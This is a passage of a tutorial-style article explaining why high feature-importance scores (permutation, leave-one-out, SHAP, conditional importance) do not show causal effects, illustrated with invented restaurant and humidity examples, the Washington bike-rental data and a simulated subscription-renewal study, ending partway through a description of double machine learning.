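# Feature importance and causation: when an important predictor influences the outcome and when it only tracks a confounder such as time of day

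## What feature importance measures and what a causal claim adds

Feature importance is a score for how much a predictive model, or the best possible prediction, relies on one of its input variables. The input variables are called features, and the variable being predicted is called the outcome. The scores exist because many models, such as neural networks or forests of several hundred decision trees, have no short, readable formula, and a ranking of the features gives some idea of where the predictions come from. People also read the ranking as a list of causes. *Inherent Inconsistencies of Feature Importance* (Harel, Obolski and Gilad-Bachrach, 2022) points out that analysts often use feature importance as a stand-in for causal analysis without saying so.

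Suppose a model predicts whether fertility treatment will lead to a live birth, and embryo quality ranks among its most important features. A procedure that improved embryo quality might produce more births, but a high importance score alone does not show that it would. *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models*, which presents one such model, warns against inferring such an effect from its scores because the data are observational, several predictors vary together, and the scores describe associations inside the model.

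A feature can score high on importance without influencing the outcome. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) describes models that gave substantial importance to a variable called "personnel", although it had no causal link to the outcome. The models did well on test data but badly on what-if questions, which ask what would happen if an input were changed.

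### Three scores, and what a zero means

In an invented example, a restaurant serves 20 guests in every daytime hour and 60 in every evening hour, and it opens for equally many of each. The street lamp outside is on in 90 per cent of the evening hours and, because of dark weather, in 10 per cent of the daytime hours. Guests pay no attention to the lamp. An analyst using only the lamp will predict 56 guests when it is on and 24 when it is off. The mean squared error of these predictions is 144, compared with 400 for always predicting the average of 40.

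Permutation importance is the rise in prediction error when the analyst shuffles one feature's values across cases. Write X for that feature, Z for all the other features, Y for the outcome, f for the model, L for the loss (a penalty for wrong predictions, such as the squared error) and E for the average over cases. With X′ as the shuffled copy of X,

permutation importance = E[L(Y, f(X′, Z))] − E[L(Y, f(X, Z))].

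Shuffling a feature preserves how often each value occurs but breaks its relationship with the outcome and with every other feature. In the restaurant, shuffling the lamp's values raises the error from 144 to 656, so the lamp's importance is 512. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, build on the measure that Leo Breiman introduced for random forests in 2001, but they divide the shuffled error by the original error, where others subtract the original from the shuffled. A ratio of 1 means the model doesn't rely on the feature, and 2 means that shuffling it doubles the error; the lamp's ratio is 4.6.

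A permutation importance of zero means that this one model predicts no worse when the feature's values are shuffled. We can infer little from it about other models. Fisher and colleagues stress that a variable on which one accurate model relies heavily may be unimportant to another that is just as accurate. Harel and colleagues give a very simple example with two identical features. The lasso, a common type of penalised regression, puts all the weight on one of them, while ridge regression, another type, splits it equally, and the predictions are the same.

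A positive score needs care too. Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, simulated an outcome that had nothing to do with two features, x₁ and x₂, which were almost exact copies of each other. Their linear model nevertheless contained the term 0.36x₁ − 0.36x₂. The term is harmless while the two features move together. Shuffling x₁ alone pulls them apart and the error jumps, so both features look important. (Conditional importance, which shuffles a feature only among cases alike in the other features, avoids this.)

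Leave-one-out importance removes the feature and trains the model again. If g is the refitted model,

leave-one-out importance = E[L(Y, g(Z))] − E[L(Y, f(X, Z))].

When the lamp is the only feature in the model, its score is 400 − 144 = 256. Adding the hour lowers the lamp's score to zero, because the hour predicts the number of guests without error. A score of zero means that the remaining features can make up for the loss of the lamp. The score depends on which other features the analyst includes, so it can change even when the lamp and the guests don't.

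SHAP values divide up a single prediction. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the formula from game theory, where the Shapley value shares out a joint payoff among players. For a model with p features,

φ(X) = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S ∪ {X}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out X, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when one knows only those features. The fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the features in S come before X. A SHAP value is therefore the average change in the expected prediction when one learns X, taken over all the orders in which one could learn the features. The SHAP values of all features add up to the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. If the lamp is the only feature, the model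 predicts 56 guests for an hour with the lamp on, and the average prediction is 40, then the lamp's SHAP value for that hour is 56 − 40 = 16 guests.

A SHAP value of zero means that these changes average to zero, either because there were none or because they cancelled out. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that a feature relevant to a prediction can get a value of exactly zero while an irrelevant one gets a nonzero value.

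A feature's SHAP value also depends on what "knowing only the features in S" means. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, consider a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second, in data where the two are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. If one averages predictions over the cases that share the second feature's value, learning that it is 1 raises the expected prediction from 1/2 to 1, and the second feature gets a SHAP value of 1/4. If one instead holds the second feature fixed and draws the first from the whole population, the second feature's SHAP value is zero. The two methods agree when the features are independent, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that they otherwise give different Shapley values.

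Janzing and colleagues prefer the second version because it treats the inputs as causes of the output, which is why the literature calls it "interventional". The name can mislead, because the output here is the number the computer returns, so an interventional SHAP value describes only how the inputs affect the software's result. Janzing and colleagues state that they are not describing causal relations in the outside world, where the predicted attribute may itself be a cause of the features.

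A feature can score as important even when it has no association with the outcome in the data. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained image classifiers on cats and dogs. In one data set a translucent watermark lay over 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, in another over half of each, and in a third over none. Five attribution methods marked the watermark as important whichever data set the model was trained on. Whether a test picture had the watermark explained more than 45 per cent of the variation in the scores, while whether the watermark carried information about the animal in the training data explained at most 3 per cent. These methods scored pixels in photographs, so the result may not apply to tables of a dozen features, but it suggests checking directly that an association exists before trying to explain it.

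### Seeing a value and setting it

A causal claim is about what would happen to the outcome if someone changed the variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(Y | do(X = x)) for the distribution of the outcome Y that would follow if someone set X to x in every case, regardless of what usually determines X. By contrast, P(Y | X = x) is the distribution of Y among cases where X happens to be x. X has a causal effect on Y if P(Y | do(X = x)) differs from P(Y | do(X = x′)) for some pair of values x and x′.

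The restaurant shows how far the two can diverge. Among hours with the lamp on the average is 56 guests, and among hours with it off 24. Now let the owner get hold of the switch. With the lamp on around the clock the average is 40 guests, and with it off around the clock it is 40 again. The causal effect is zero. Writing z for the hour (day or evening), the formulas are

P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(Y | x, z) · P(z | x)

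P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | x, z) · P(z)

and they differ only in the last factor. Observing that the lamp is on makes an evening hour more likely, and evenings bring guests. Switching the lamp on does not make it evening.

Here the hour is a confounder, a variable that influences both the feature and the outcome and so makes them vary together. A causal diagram shows this with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and no chain of arrows leads back to its start. The restaurant's diagram is lamp ← hour → guests. Martin and Haufe (2026) explain in *cc-Shapley* that intervening on a variable amounts to deleting every arrow that points into it. Intervening on the lamp therefore deletes the arrow from the hour, which leaves nothing connecting the lamp to the guests.

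A diagram also helps to work out why a feature predicts an outcome. The feature may cause the outcome, either directly or through a mediator, a variable on the causal path between them (M in X → M → Y). The outcome may instead cause the feature. Diabetes, for example, raises blood glucose, so glucose predicts diabetes, but lowering one glucose reading does not cure the disease. Or a confounder may influence both. A predictive model uses all of these relationships without distinguishing between them. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020), in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*, simulated five features, three of which did not cause the outcome, and fitted a linear model that explained 94 per cent of the variance. The five weights ranged in size from 0.323 to 0.342, so nobody could have identified the two causes from them.

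The remaining route, through a collider, is less intuitive. A collider is a common effect of two causes, shown in a diagram as a variable where two arrows meet. Even if the causes are unrelated, they become associated among cases with the same value of the collider. In an example from Harel and colleagues, smoking causes cancer and also leads people to chew more gum, and doctors recommend gum to patients with earache (cancer ← smoking → gum ← earache). A researcher wants to predict cancer but has no data on smoking.

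Earache has zero importance as the only feature in the model, because it is independent of cancer. Gum is important on its own because it tracks smoking. When the model includes both, earache becomes important too, because someone who chews gum but has no earache probably chews it for another reason and is more likely to be a smoker. Harel and colleagues add that a naive researcher might then conclude that gum is a cure. But their own diagram seems to imply that gum would still be associated with more cancer, and that earache would look protective instead. Neither reading makes sense as medical advice, although using both features does improve the model's predictions.

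If the researcher had recruited only gum chewers, the same link between earache and cancer would appear in the data even without gum chewing as a feature. The diagram therefore also needs to include how the sample was selected.

Martin and Haufe give a numerical example. A patient eats breakfast before a glucose test, and the reading equals 85 plus 0.4 times the carbohydrate intake, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise with a standard deviation of 10. Fifteen per cent of patients have diabetes. A reading of 135 after an intake of 60 implies a 66 per cent chance of diabetes, but the same reading after an intake of 100 implies a chance of about 0.3 per cent, because the breakfast already accounts for the high glucose. Ordinary Shapley values therefore show carbohydrates as lowering the probability of diabetes. Martin and Haufe propose a variant that treats the other features as set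 by intervention, which gives carbohydrates no importance. But computing it requires the causal diagram, which users of importance scores usually hope to do without.

### Five meanings of "irrelevant"

Much of the confusion comes from the word "important". *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant, five of which matter here. The last column applies each to the street lamp, in data that also include the hour.

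| Notion | The feature is irrelevant when | The street lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | changing it never changes the model's prediction | irrelevant in the best model |
| Marginal | it is statistically independent of the outcome | relevant (56 guests against 24) |
| Conditional | it carries no information about the outcome beyond the other features | irrelevant |
| Risk-based | the best model of a given type predicts equally well without it | irrelevant |
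| Causal | setting it to different values leaves the distribution of the outcome as it was | irrelevant |

Without the hour in the data, the lamp becomes relevant in every sense except the causal one. Raskutti and colleagues simulated this situation with six features that are noisy copies of six hidden variables, where only the hidden variables drive the outcome. All six features are relevant in the functional, marginal, conditional and risk-based senses, but none has any causal effect. An analyst who computed every standard importance score on these data would find that the scores agree, but their agreement would be no evidence that the features influence the outcome.

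A feature can also cause the outcome yet have zero conditional importance, if it acts only through another feature in the model. Suppose X determines M and M determines Y. Changing X changes M and therefore Y, so X is a cause of Y, but it adds no information once the model includes M. For example, if a drug prevents strokes solely by lowering blood pressure, it would look useless in a model that includes the patients' later blood pressure. Whether a score detects such a cause depends on how it treats the other features. In Raskutti and colleagues' simulated chains of three variables, a Shapley-type score gave the early variables considerable weight because it averages over sets of features that lack the later ones. A variant that uses a feature's smallest contribution instead of the average gave the early variables no weight.

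A feature can also have conditional relevance without marginal relevance. Suppose the outcome is 1 if two fair coins land differently and 0 otherwise. Neither coin alone helps predict the outcome, but together they determine it. The example also shows a limit of the causal definition, which is based on the outcome's distribution across a population. Forcing one coin to heads leaves the outcome at even odds, so the coin has no causal effect under this definition, even though turning it over would change the outcome in every individual case. Raskutti and colleagues list features of this kind as causally relevant in their simulations, which does not quite fit their own definition.

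### What randomisation does and what adjustment needs

A randomised experiment assigns the variable of interest by chance. Suppose the restaurant's owner tosses a coin at the start of every hour and sets the lamp accordingly. The coin is now the lamp's only cause, so the arrow from the hour to the lamp is gone. Evening hours will make up about half of the hours with the lamp on and about half of those with it off. The averages come out near 40 in both groups, apart from chance differences that shrink as the hours accumulate. The owner doesn't need to list the confounders, because the coin also breaks the lamp's link to the weather and to anything else that nobody thought of.

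Raskutti and colleagues prove that, under randomisation, a feature is marginally irrelevant exactly when it is causally irrelevant. Their proof also requires consistency and positivity. Consistency means that a case that receives the value x shows the outcome it would have had if someone had set x. Positivity means that every value under comparison has some chance of occurring. The result applies to a simple comparison of groups, but not to every importance score computed on experimental data. For example, if the analyst of a randomised drug trial includes blood pressure measured after treatment in the model, the drug's importance can still drop to zero.

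When researchers can't randomise, they adjust for suspected confounders. They compare cases that have the same values of those confounders, then average the differences, weighted by how common those values are in the whole population, as the second formula above does. The restaurant has 60 guests in evening hours and 20 in daytime hours, whether the lamp is on or off. The adjusted difference is therefore zero, the same result as with the coin.

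For this to work, the adjustment variables have to block every path that connects the feature to the outcome through an arrow into the feature. Pearl calls these back-door paths. Measuring the confounder itself is not always necessary. Janzing and colleagues give a case in which an unrecorded common cause influences the feature and two other variables, and affects the outcome only through those two, so adjusting for the two is enough. But adjusting for more variables is not always better. Adjusting for a mediator removes part of the effect being measured, and adjusting for a collider can create an association where there was none, as adjusting for the earache did. The choice of variables therefore depends on the diagram, which has to come from knowledge of the subject because, as Martin and Haufe point out, observations alone do not in general determine it.

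When that knowledge is available, ordinary model summaries can sometimes have a causal interpretation. Molnar and colleagues mention the partial dependence plot, a curve of the average prediction as one feature varies. It shows the average causal effect if the model predicts well and the other features happen to form a valid adjustment set. Double machine learning is a more deliberate way to estimate a causal effect. It predicts the feature and the outcome from the confounders, then relates the parts of each that those predictions leave unexplained. It also relies on having the right confounders.

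Adjustment also requires comparable cases. If the lamp had been on in every evening hour and off in every daytime hour, there would be no evening hours with the lamp off for comparison, and no statistical method could separate the lamp's effect from that of the hour without further assumptions.

Adjusting for a confounder fully removes its effect only if the data record it accurately. Confounding by a variable that the data omit or record badly is called unmeasured confounding. If the restaurant's log has day and evening switched in a random one-fifth of hours, adjusting for the log reduces the lamp's apparent effect only from 32 guests to about 27. The remaining 27 are also spurious, but nothing in the data on the lamp, the time of day or the guest count would reveal this.

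## Bike rentals: humidity, temperature and the hour of the day

Capital Bikeshare rents out bicycles in Washington, D.C., and logs every trip. Hadi Fanaee-T and João Gama added up the rentals for each hour of 2011 and 2012 and matched each total with a weather report, producing a table of 17,379 records. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bike Sharing* (2013) page lists features including the hour, season, type of day, temperature, humidity, wind speed and a four-level weather rating. Fanaee-T and Gama wanted to detect events in the city from unusual numbers of rentals, but researchers now often use the table to test methods for explaining predictive models.

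*GAMI-Net* (2020) fits the Washington bike rental data with a neural network that adds up readable curves. The hour of the day is the most important predictor in this model, with 39.2 per cent of the importance, and rentals peak around 8 am and 5 pm. The year comes second, because the system was growing, and the "feeling" temperature third. *How does weather affect bikeshare use?*, which covers nearly 100 million trips in forty cities, also found that time of day was the most significant variable, particularly on weekdays, followed by precipitation.

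Humidity also varies with the hour. The sun warms the air during the day, and warm air can hold more water vapour, so relative humidity tends to fall towards the afternoon and peak around dawn, when few people ride. Humidity would therefore predict rentals even if it had no effect on people's decisions to ride. In that case the diagram would be humidity ← hour → rentals, as for the restaurant's street lamp. In the real city, there may also be an arrow from humidity to rentals.

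### An invented city where humidity has no effect

Suppose day and night hours are equally common, with 200 rentals in each day hour and 20 in each night hour. Humidity is high in 20 per cent of day hours and 80 per cent of night hours, and riders ignore it.

| | Humid | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 10% of all hours, 200 rentals each | 40% of all hours, 200 rentals each |
| Night | 40% of all hours, 20 rentals each | 10% of all hours, 20 rentals each |

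Half of all hours are humid, and four-fifths of those are at night. The averages are

humid hours: 0.2 × 200 + 0.8 × 20 = 56 rentals

dry hours: 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 20 = 164 rentals.

A model given only humidity will predict these two numbers. In a humid hour its prediction is 144 too low if it is day and 36 too high if it is night, so the mean squared error is 0.2 × 144² + 0.8 × 36² = 5,184. The dry hours give the same figure. Now shuffle humidity across all hours. Every hour, day or night, has an even chance of a prediction of 56 or 164, so half the errors are 144 and half are 36, and the mean squared error becomes (144² + 36²) / 2 = 11,016. The permutation importance of humidity is the difference, 5,832. (If rentals varied at random around 200 and 20, both errors would grow by the same amount and the difference would stay the same.)

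Once the model is also given the hour, it predicts 200 rentals during the day and 20 at night without using humidity. Shuffling humidity then does not raise the error.

This depends on an accurate record of the hour. Suppose the log has day and night the wrong way round in 10 per cent of hours, and take 1,000 hours recorded as day. Of these, 900 really are day hours, 180 of them humid and 720 dry. The other 100 are night hours, 80 humid and 20 dry. Within the hours recorded as day, the averages are now

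humid: (180 × 200 + 80 × 20) / 260 ≈ 145 rentals

dry: (720 × 200 + 20 × 20) / 740 ≈ 195 rentals.

Among hours recorded as night, humid hours average about 25 rentals and dry hours about 75. The gap is also about 50 among hours recorded as day. With one log entry in ten wrong, nearly half of the original spurious gap of 108 remains. A humid hour recorded as day has a fair chance of being a mislabelled night hour, so a good model uses humidity to correct the log. Shuffling humidity now raises the model's error by about 1,276. Statisticians call this remaining influence of the confounder residual confounding.

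The hour in the Washington data comes from the rental system's clock and is presumably accurate, but an analyst can reintroduce the problem by handling it crudely. Replacing the 24 hours with "day" and "night" removes the difference between 8 am and noon. A linear regression that treats the hour as a number from 0 to 23 fits a straight line to a day with two peaks in rentals. In both cases, the model fails to capture some of the hour's influence and can attribute it to humidity instead.

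### Shuffling only among similar cases

Conditional importance is the importance a feature keeps when it is shuffled only among cases alike in the other features. In the notation used for permutation importance, with X̃ as a replacement drawn from the values that X takes among cases with the same Z,

conditional importance = E[L(Y, f(X̃, Z))] − E[L(Y, f(X, Z))].

The restriction keeps the combinations of feature values realistic. Ordinary shuffling can put a July temperature into a January record, and the error then depends on the model's predictions for conditions absent from its training data.

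Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues developed an early version in *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (2008). Ordinary shuffling tests both whether a feature is independent of the outcome and whether it is independent of the other features. A feature can therefore get a positive score only because it is related to the other features, and such a score doesn't measure its value for prediction. In their surgical example, hospitals with more complications also have more deaths, but the association disappears among equally ill patients.

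Their method borrows its definition of "alike" from the random forest itself. For each tree, it

1. measures the tree's accuracy on records that were not used to grow it;
2. collects the points at which the tree splits the other features, and cuts the data into a grid of cells at those points;
3. shuffles the feature of interest within each cell and measures the accuracy again;
4. takes the loss of accuracy as the feature's importance in that tree.

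If a tree splits the hour at 7 am and 8 pm and the temperature at 15 °C, the humidity at noon on a warm day can be swapped only with the humidity from another warm daytime hour. The final importance score is the average over all trees.

Strobl and colleagues tested this on simulated data with twelve features, four of them strongly correlated. Ordinary shuffling greatly overrated the correlated features, including one with no effect. The conditional version overrated the weaker ones much less but did not remove the bias. *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation* later found that, in some settings, the conditional scores favoured the uncorrelated features, and that neither score matched the model that generated the data. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, revised the algorithm and added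 a threshold that moves the score towards either the conditional or the ordinary version.

An analyst may also want to hold only some features fixed. König, Molnar and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Feature Importance*, allow any conditioning set, even one with variables that the model never received. In the invented city, the analyst can take the model that has only humidity and shuffle humidity separately among day hours and among night hours. A fifth of day hours and four-fifths of night hours are still humid, so the error stays at 5,184 and the importance falls from 5,832 to zero. Without training a new model, the analyst has found that humidity was a proxy for the hour. With a partial set, however, König and colleagues show that a positive score can come from either the feature's link to the outcome or its link to the features left out of the set.

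Realistic replacement values are hard to draw when there are several features of different types. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (Blesch, Koenen and colleagues, 2025) draws them using a random forest that learns which combinations of values occur. The algorithm first makes fake records by shuffling every column separately, and trains a random forest to tell them from real ones. The trees can only do this by splitting the data where features depend on each other. The algorithm then draws better fakes from the leaves, which are the groups of similar records at the ends of the branches, and trains a new forest to detect those. It repeats this until the forest does no better than guessing, which means the features are roughly independent of each other within each leaf.

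To replace the hour in one record, the method weights the leaves by how well they fit the values being held fixed, picks a leaf according to those weights and draws an hour from it. Conditioning on different features only requires new weights, so the forest does not have to be retrained.

Very small leaves contain almost identical records, so the replacements hardly differ from the originals and the method can miss real importance. Large leaves mix dissimilar records, which brings back some of the bias of ordinary shuffling. With at least 20 records per leaf, the method wrongly flagged a useless feature in about 5 per cent of simulated data sets, the rate expected at the usual significance level.

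### What happened in the Washington data

Blesch and colleagues used 8,645 of the hourly records. They trained a random forest on two-thirds of them, measured importance on the rest, and repeated this 50 times. Hour, temperature and humidity all lost a considerable part of their importance when they held the other features fixed. The working-day feature lost very little, as expected, since neither the weather nor the time of day affects the calendar. For hour and temperature, they also tried holding fewer features fixed.

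| Held fixed | Importance of the hour | Importance of the temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Working day | rises | rises |
| Temperature | falls | |
| Temperature and season | falls further | |
| Season | | falls drastically |
| Season and hour | | falls further |
| All other features | falls considerably | falls considerably |

Blesch and colleagues explain the first row by an interaction, since people ride at different times on their days off. This doesn't quite explain the rise for the hour if the comparison is with ordinary shuffling. Every hour is about equally common on working days and other days, so holding the type of day fixed should leave the distribution of replacement hours unchanged. The rise may come from the way the forest draws its values, or Blesch and colleagues may have meant a comparison with holding everything fixed.

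The fall in the hour's importance is also uncertain. Wang, Katta and colleagues (2026), in *LUCID*, analysed the 2011 records with the same kind of features but another way of drawing replacements, and found that the other features barely predict the hour. If so, holding them fixed should change the hour's importance little. Their measure of predictability may have missed a relationship because it uses averages, and hours are cyclical. The hours from 6 pm to 5 am, numbered 18 to 23 and 0 to 5, average 11.5, the same as all 24 hours. A feature that separated these hours perfectly from the other twelve would therefore score zero for predicting the hour. Small leaves could also have artificially lowered the hour's importance in the earlier analysis. Running both samplers on the same trained model would make the two results easier to reconcile.

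There is less doubt about temperature. Wang and colleagues found that the other features predict it very well, and season alone accounts for much of that predictability.

### Added information is not the same as effect

Conditional importance measures how much information a feature adds beyond the other features in the model. It can therefore remove a spurious predictor, such as humidity in the invented city, but it can also remove a genuine cause.

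Suppose humidity does affect rentals in the invented city, and the log is accurate. Every humid hour, day or night, has ten fewer rentals than it otherwise would. The conditional importance of humidity is then 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 10² = 32. The importance is lower if humidity follows the time of day more closely, even though riders respond to it in the same way. If only 1 per cent of day hours and 99 per cent of night hours are humid, it is 2 × 0.01 × 0.99 × 10², or about 2. If all night hours are humid and no day hours are, it is zero, because shuffling humidity within the day hours or within the night hours changes nothing.

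In the city where humidity has no effect but the log is wrong in one hour out of ten, shuffling humidity only among hours with the same recorded label gives a conditional importance of about 982. This is about thirty times the 32 for the real effect. Conditional importance therefore does not protect against a badly measured confounder, and ranking by size would put the spurious feature far above the real one.

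The same loss occurs with less artificial features. In *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) simulate an outcome equal to 2x₁ + x₃ plus noise. A third feature, x₂, has no effect on the outcome but has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Ordinary shuffling of a random forest's inputs gives x₁ a score of 6.67, x₂ a score of 0.15 and x₃ a score of 1.82. Conditional shuffling gives 3.06, 0.004 and 1.87. It correctly reduces x₂'s score to almost zero, but it also cuts x₁'s score by more than half, even though x₁'s effect on the outcome is unchanged.

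Wang and colleagues score a feature by the change in the prediction instead of the rise in error. For a model that just returns x₁, where x₁ has a correlation of ρ with x₂, they give the average conditional score for x₁ as 2(1 − ρ²). This is 0.38 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.04 at 0.99, while ordinary shuffling gives 2 whatever the correlation.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this deflation as serious a problem as the unrealistic combinations that conditional shuffling avoids. They point out that someone may later be able to control the two features separately and will then want to know what each does. Their score, based on how the prediction responds to small changes in a feature, avoids both problems. But it still describes the fitted model, and they warn against interpreting it causally when the data are observational.

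Shuffling overlapping features together recovers some of the importance that is lost when each is shuffled alone. When Wang and colleagues shuffled temperature, humidity and season together in the bike data, the group's importance was well above the sum of the three separate scores during the day, especially in the evening rush hour. If only temperature is shuffled, its values can't change much because they are limited by the season, but if both are shuffled, they can change together. The individual scores are therefore low partly because the features duplicate each other's information. We still can't tell from the group's score which of the three influences riders.

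Ordinary importance can give a high score to a correlated feature that has no effect of its own. *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature* calls this "not outright wrong", because there are different concepts of importance. Ewald and colleagues note that no single score can show both whether a feature is informative by itself and whether it remains informative given the others.

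For a causal question, the diagram should determine which features to hold fixed. The hour influences rentals partly through temperature, since afternoons are warmer than nights and people prefer to ride when it is warm (hour → temperature → rentals). Temperature is therefore a mediator, and Blesch and colleagues suggest that holding it fixed absorbs some of the hour's influence. When it is warm, the algorithm is more likely to replace the hour with an afternoon one, so the shuffled hour stays closer to the true one and the error rises less. Anyone who wants to measure the hour's whole influence should leave temperature out of the conditioning set. Measuring the influence of temperature, however, requires including the hour, because it affects both temperature and rentals. A ranking that holds all other features fixed when scoring each one is unsuitable for measuring the hour's whole influence.

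### What the hour stands for

Zhu and Apley illustrate their warning with scurvy. Sailors who consumed citrus avoided the disease, but boiled citrus juice didn't prevent it, because boiling degrades vitamin C. Citrus was a good predictor because it usually contained the vitamin. Similarly, the hour predicts bike rentals because working hours, daylight, sleep and the weather vary with it, not because the time on a clock makes people ride.

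Comparing working days with other days can help separate the effect of commuting from that of daylight, because both kinds of day have the same daylight. Wang and colleagues found that the importance of the hour peaks sharply during the morning and evening commuting periods on working days, and that these peaks are largely absent on other days. Daylight can't explain that difference, so commuting very probably accounts for the peaks.

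Daylight is harder to isolate, because 6 pm in June is both lighter and warmer than 6 pm in December. The change to summer time offers a better comparison. Clocks in Washington go forward by an hour on the second Sunday in March. The hour after 6 pm is mostly dusk or darkness on the Friday before and daylight on the Monday after, while office hours stay the same and the season barely changes. The data include only two such weekends, and one of them could easily be rainy, so an analyst would need more years.

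An analyst can estimate the effect of the weather by comparing the same hour on different days. At 8 am on the working days of one June, commuting and daylight are practically constant, but some mornings are humid and others dry, for reasons unrelated to anyone's working hours. To use all the data, the analyst can subtract the average for the same hour, type of day and month from each humidity reading and each rental count, then check whether the remainders vary together. Months in 2011 and 2012 need separate averages because the system had grown. In the invented city, the rental remainders are all zero, so the apparent effect of humidity disappears.

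In the real city, this comparison removes the hour as a confounder but leaves the rest of the weather. Rain raises humidity and also keeps people off bicycles, so humid mornings would have fewer rentals even if humidity had no effect on riders. The data include rain only as part of the four-step weather grade, and one step combines light rain with light snow. Some weather reports are also missing, and Fanaee-T and Gama filled the gaps with the nearest report, at worst almost five hours away. Adjusting for this grade is likely to leave some confounding, just as adjusting for the faulty log did. *The impact of weather conditions on bikeshare trips in Washington, DC* (Gebhart and Noland, 2014) used finer weather data, with rainfall, snow, fog and humidity as separate hourly variables.

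Parafita, Garriga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference*, analyse the Washington data in more explicitly causal terms. They draw a diagram of the features, train a single model in which each variable depends on its direct causes in the diagram, and use it to calculate Shapley values from the rentals that would follow if someone set the features to given values. The hour has the largest influence. Temperature has the largest influence of the weather variables, reducing rentals below 15 °C and above 35 °C. Humidity matters only above 80 per cent. They present the analysis as an illustration and ask readers not to rely on its conclusions, which depend on the diagram being right. The humidity result calls for particular caution because rain is most likely in very humid hours. Repeating the same-hour comparison using only hours without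 rain would be a simple check.

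## Subscription renewals: a simulation in which the true effects are known

Nobody knows the true effect of humidity on bike rentals in Washington, so importance scores can't be checked against it. A simulation allows this check because the people who build it choose every cause. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, Dillon, LaRiviere, SHAP co-developer Scott Lundberg and colleagues simulate 10,000 customers of a subscription product and predict which will renew.

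In a prediction task, the aim is to forecast the outcome accurately for cases like those in the training data, as when a finance department estimates next year's revenue. In a causal task, the aim is to find out how the outcome would change if someone changed a feature. A department that wants to keep more customers needs to know this before it spends money on discounts or advertising.

### The invented customers

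The predictive model receives eight features: the discount, ad spend, monthly usage, the time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, interactions with the customer, and the state of the regional economy. The simulation also contains two variables that the model never receives, the number of bugs the customer ran into and how much the customer needs the product ("product need").

Need follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, plus 0.1 for each sales call. The computer works out each customer's chance of renewing and then draws the result at random. Multiplying out the constants in the code gives

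log-odds of renewal = 1.26 · need + 0.56 · usage + 0.70 · economy + 0.35 · discount + 0.035 · calls + 0.105 · interactions − 0.0175 · bugs encountered + 0.7 / (t/4 + 0.25) + 0 · ad spend − 2.8 + noise,

where t is the time since the last upgrade, on a scale from 0 to 20. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of renewing divided by the chance of not renewing, so zero means an even chance. One extra unit of need takes a customer from an even chance to 78 per cent. A discount of 50 per cent, the largest possible, takes the same customer only to 54 per cent. Ad spend does nothing, and bugs reported do not appear in the equation at all.

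The features also depend on one another. Customers who need the product less get larger discounts, averaging about 31 per cent at a need of −1 and 19 per cent at +1, with a lot of random variation around both. Ad spend closely follows monthly usage and jumps for customers who have just upgraded. Heavy users run into more bugs, and customers with a high need report a larger share of the bugs they encounter.

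### SHAP values against the true effects

Dillon and colleagues fitted these data with XGBoost, a program that builds many small decision trees in turn, each correcting the errors of the ones before. The model's three most important features were discount, ad spend and bugs reported. Because they had written the simulation, Dillon and colleagues could also set a feature to the same value for every customer, run the simulation again and measure the true effect.

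| Feature | What the SHAP values suggest | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | more reports, more renewals | none |
| Discount | larger discounts, fewer renewals | slightly more renewals |
| Ad spend | more spending, more renewals | none |
| Economy | better economy, more renewals | the same |
| Sales calls | more calls, slightly more renewals | a larger increase |

None of the three top features would be much use to someone trying to keep customers. Encountering a bug lowers the log-odds of renewal by less than 0.02, but a customer who files several bug reports probably uses the product heavily and can't easily do without it. The sales staff offer discounts to customers who seem likely to leave, so a discount is a sign that the customer has less need for the product.

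The importance of ad spend is misleading for a different reason. The data include everything that determines ad spend except a little noise, so the model could have relied on usage and the last upgrade instead. But XGBoost penalises complicated models, and using a single feature that summarises these two real causes of renewal keeps the model simpler. Dillon and colleagues point out that this mistake is harder to catch. Engineers would refuse to add bugs to the product, but the idea that advertising keeps customers sounds reasonable, so the company might discover the mistake only after spending the money.

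The model estimates the economy's effect correctly because the economy varies independently of everything else that influences renewal. An analyst can use the data to check that a feature is unrelated to the other recorded features, but not that it is unrelated to unrecorded ones, so relying on even this correct result requires some knowledge of the business.

Dillon and colleagues say the model underestimates the effect of sales calls because it attributes part of that effect to another feature, interactions. Each call counts as an interaction, so it adds 0.035 to the log-odds directly and 0.105 through interactions. In their code, a call also raises need by 0.1, which adds another 0.126. The total is about 0.27 per call, and only an eighth of it is direct. When they trained a model on sales calls alone, its SHAP values were closer to the truth. This works here because the simulation assigns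 calls at random. In a real company, staff choose whom to call, so leaving out the other features could introduce confounding.

### Double machine learning

For ad spend, the confounders are in the data, and the task is to adjust for them properly. Dillon and colleagues used double machine learning, which Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, developed for cases with many confounders or complicated ones. It has three steps:

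1. Train a model to predict the feature of interest from the confounders, and subtract the prediction from the actual value.
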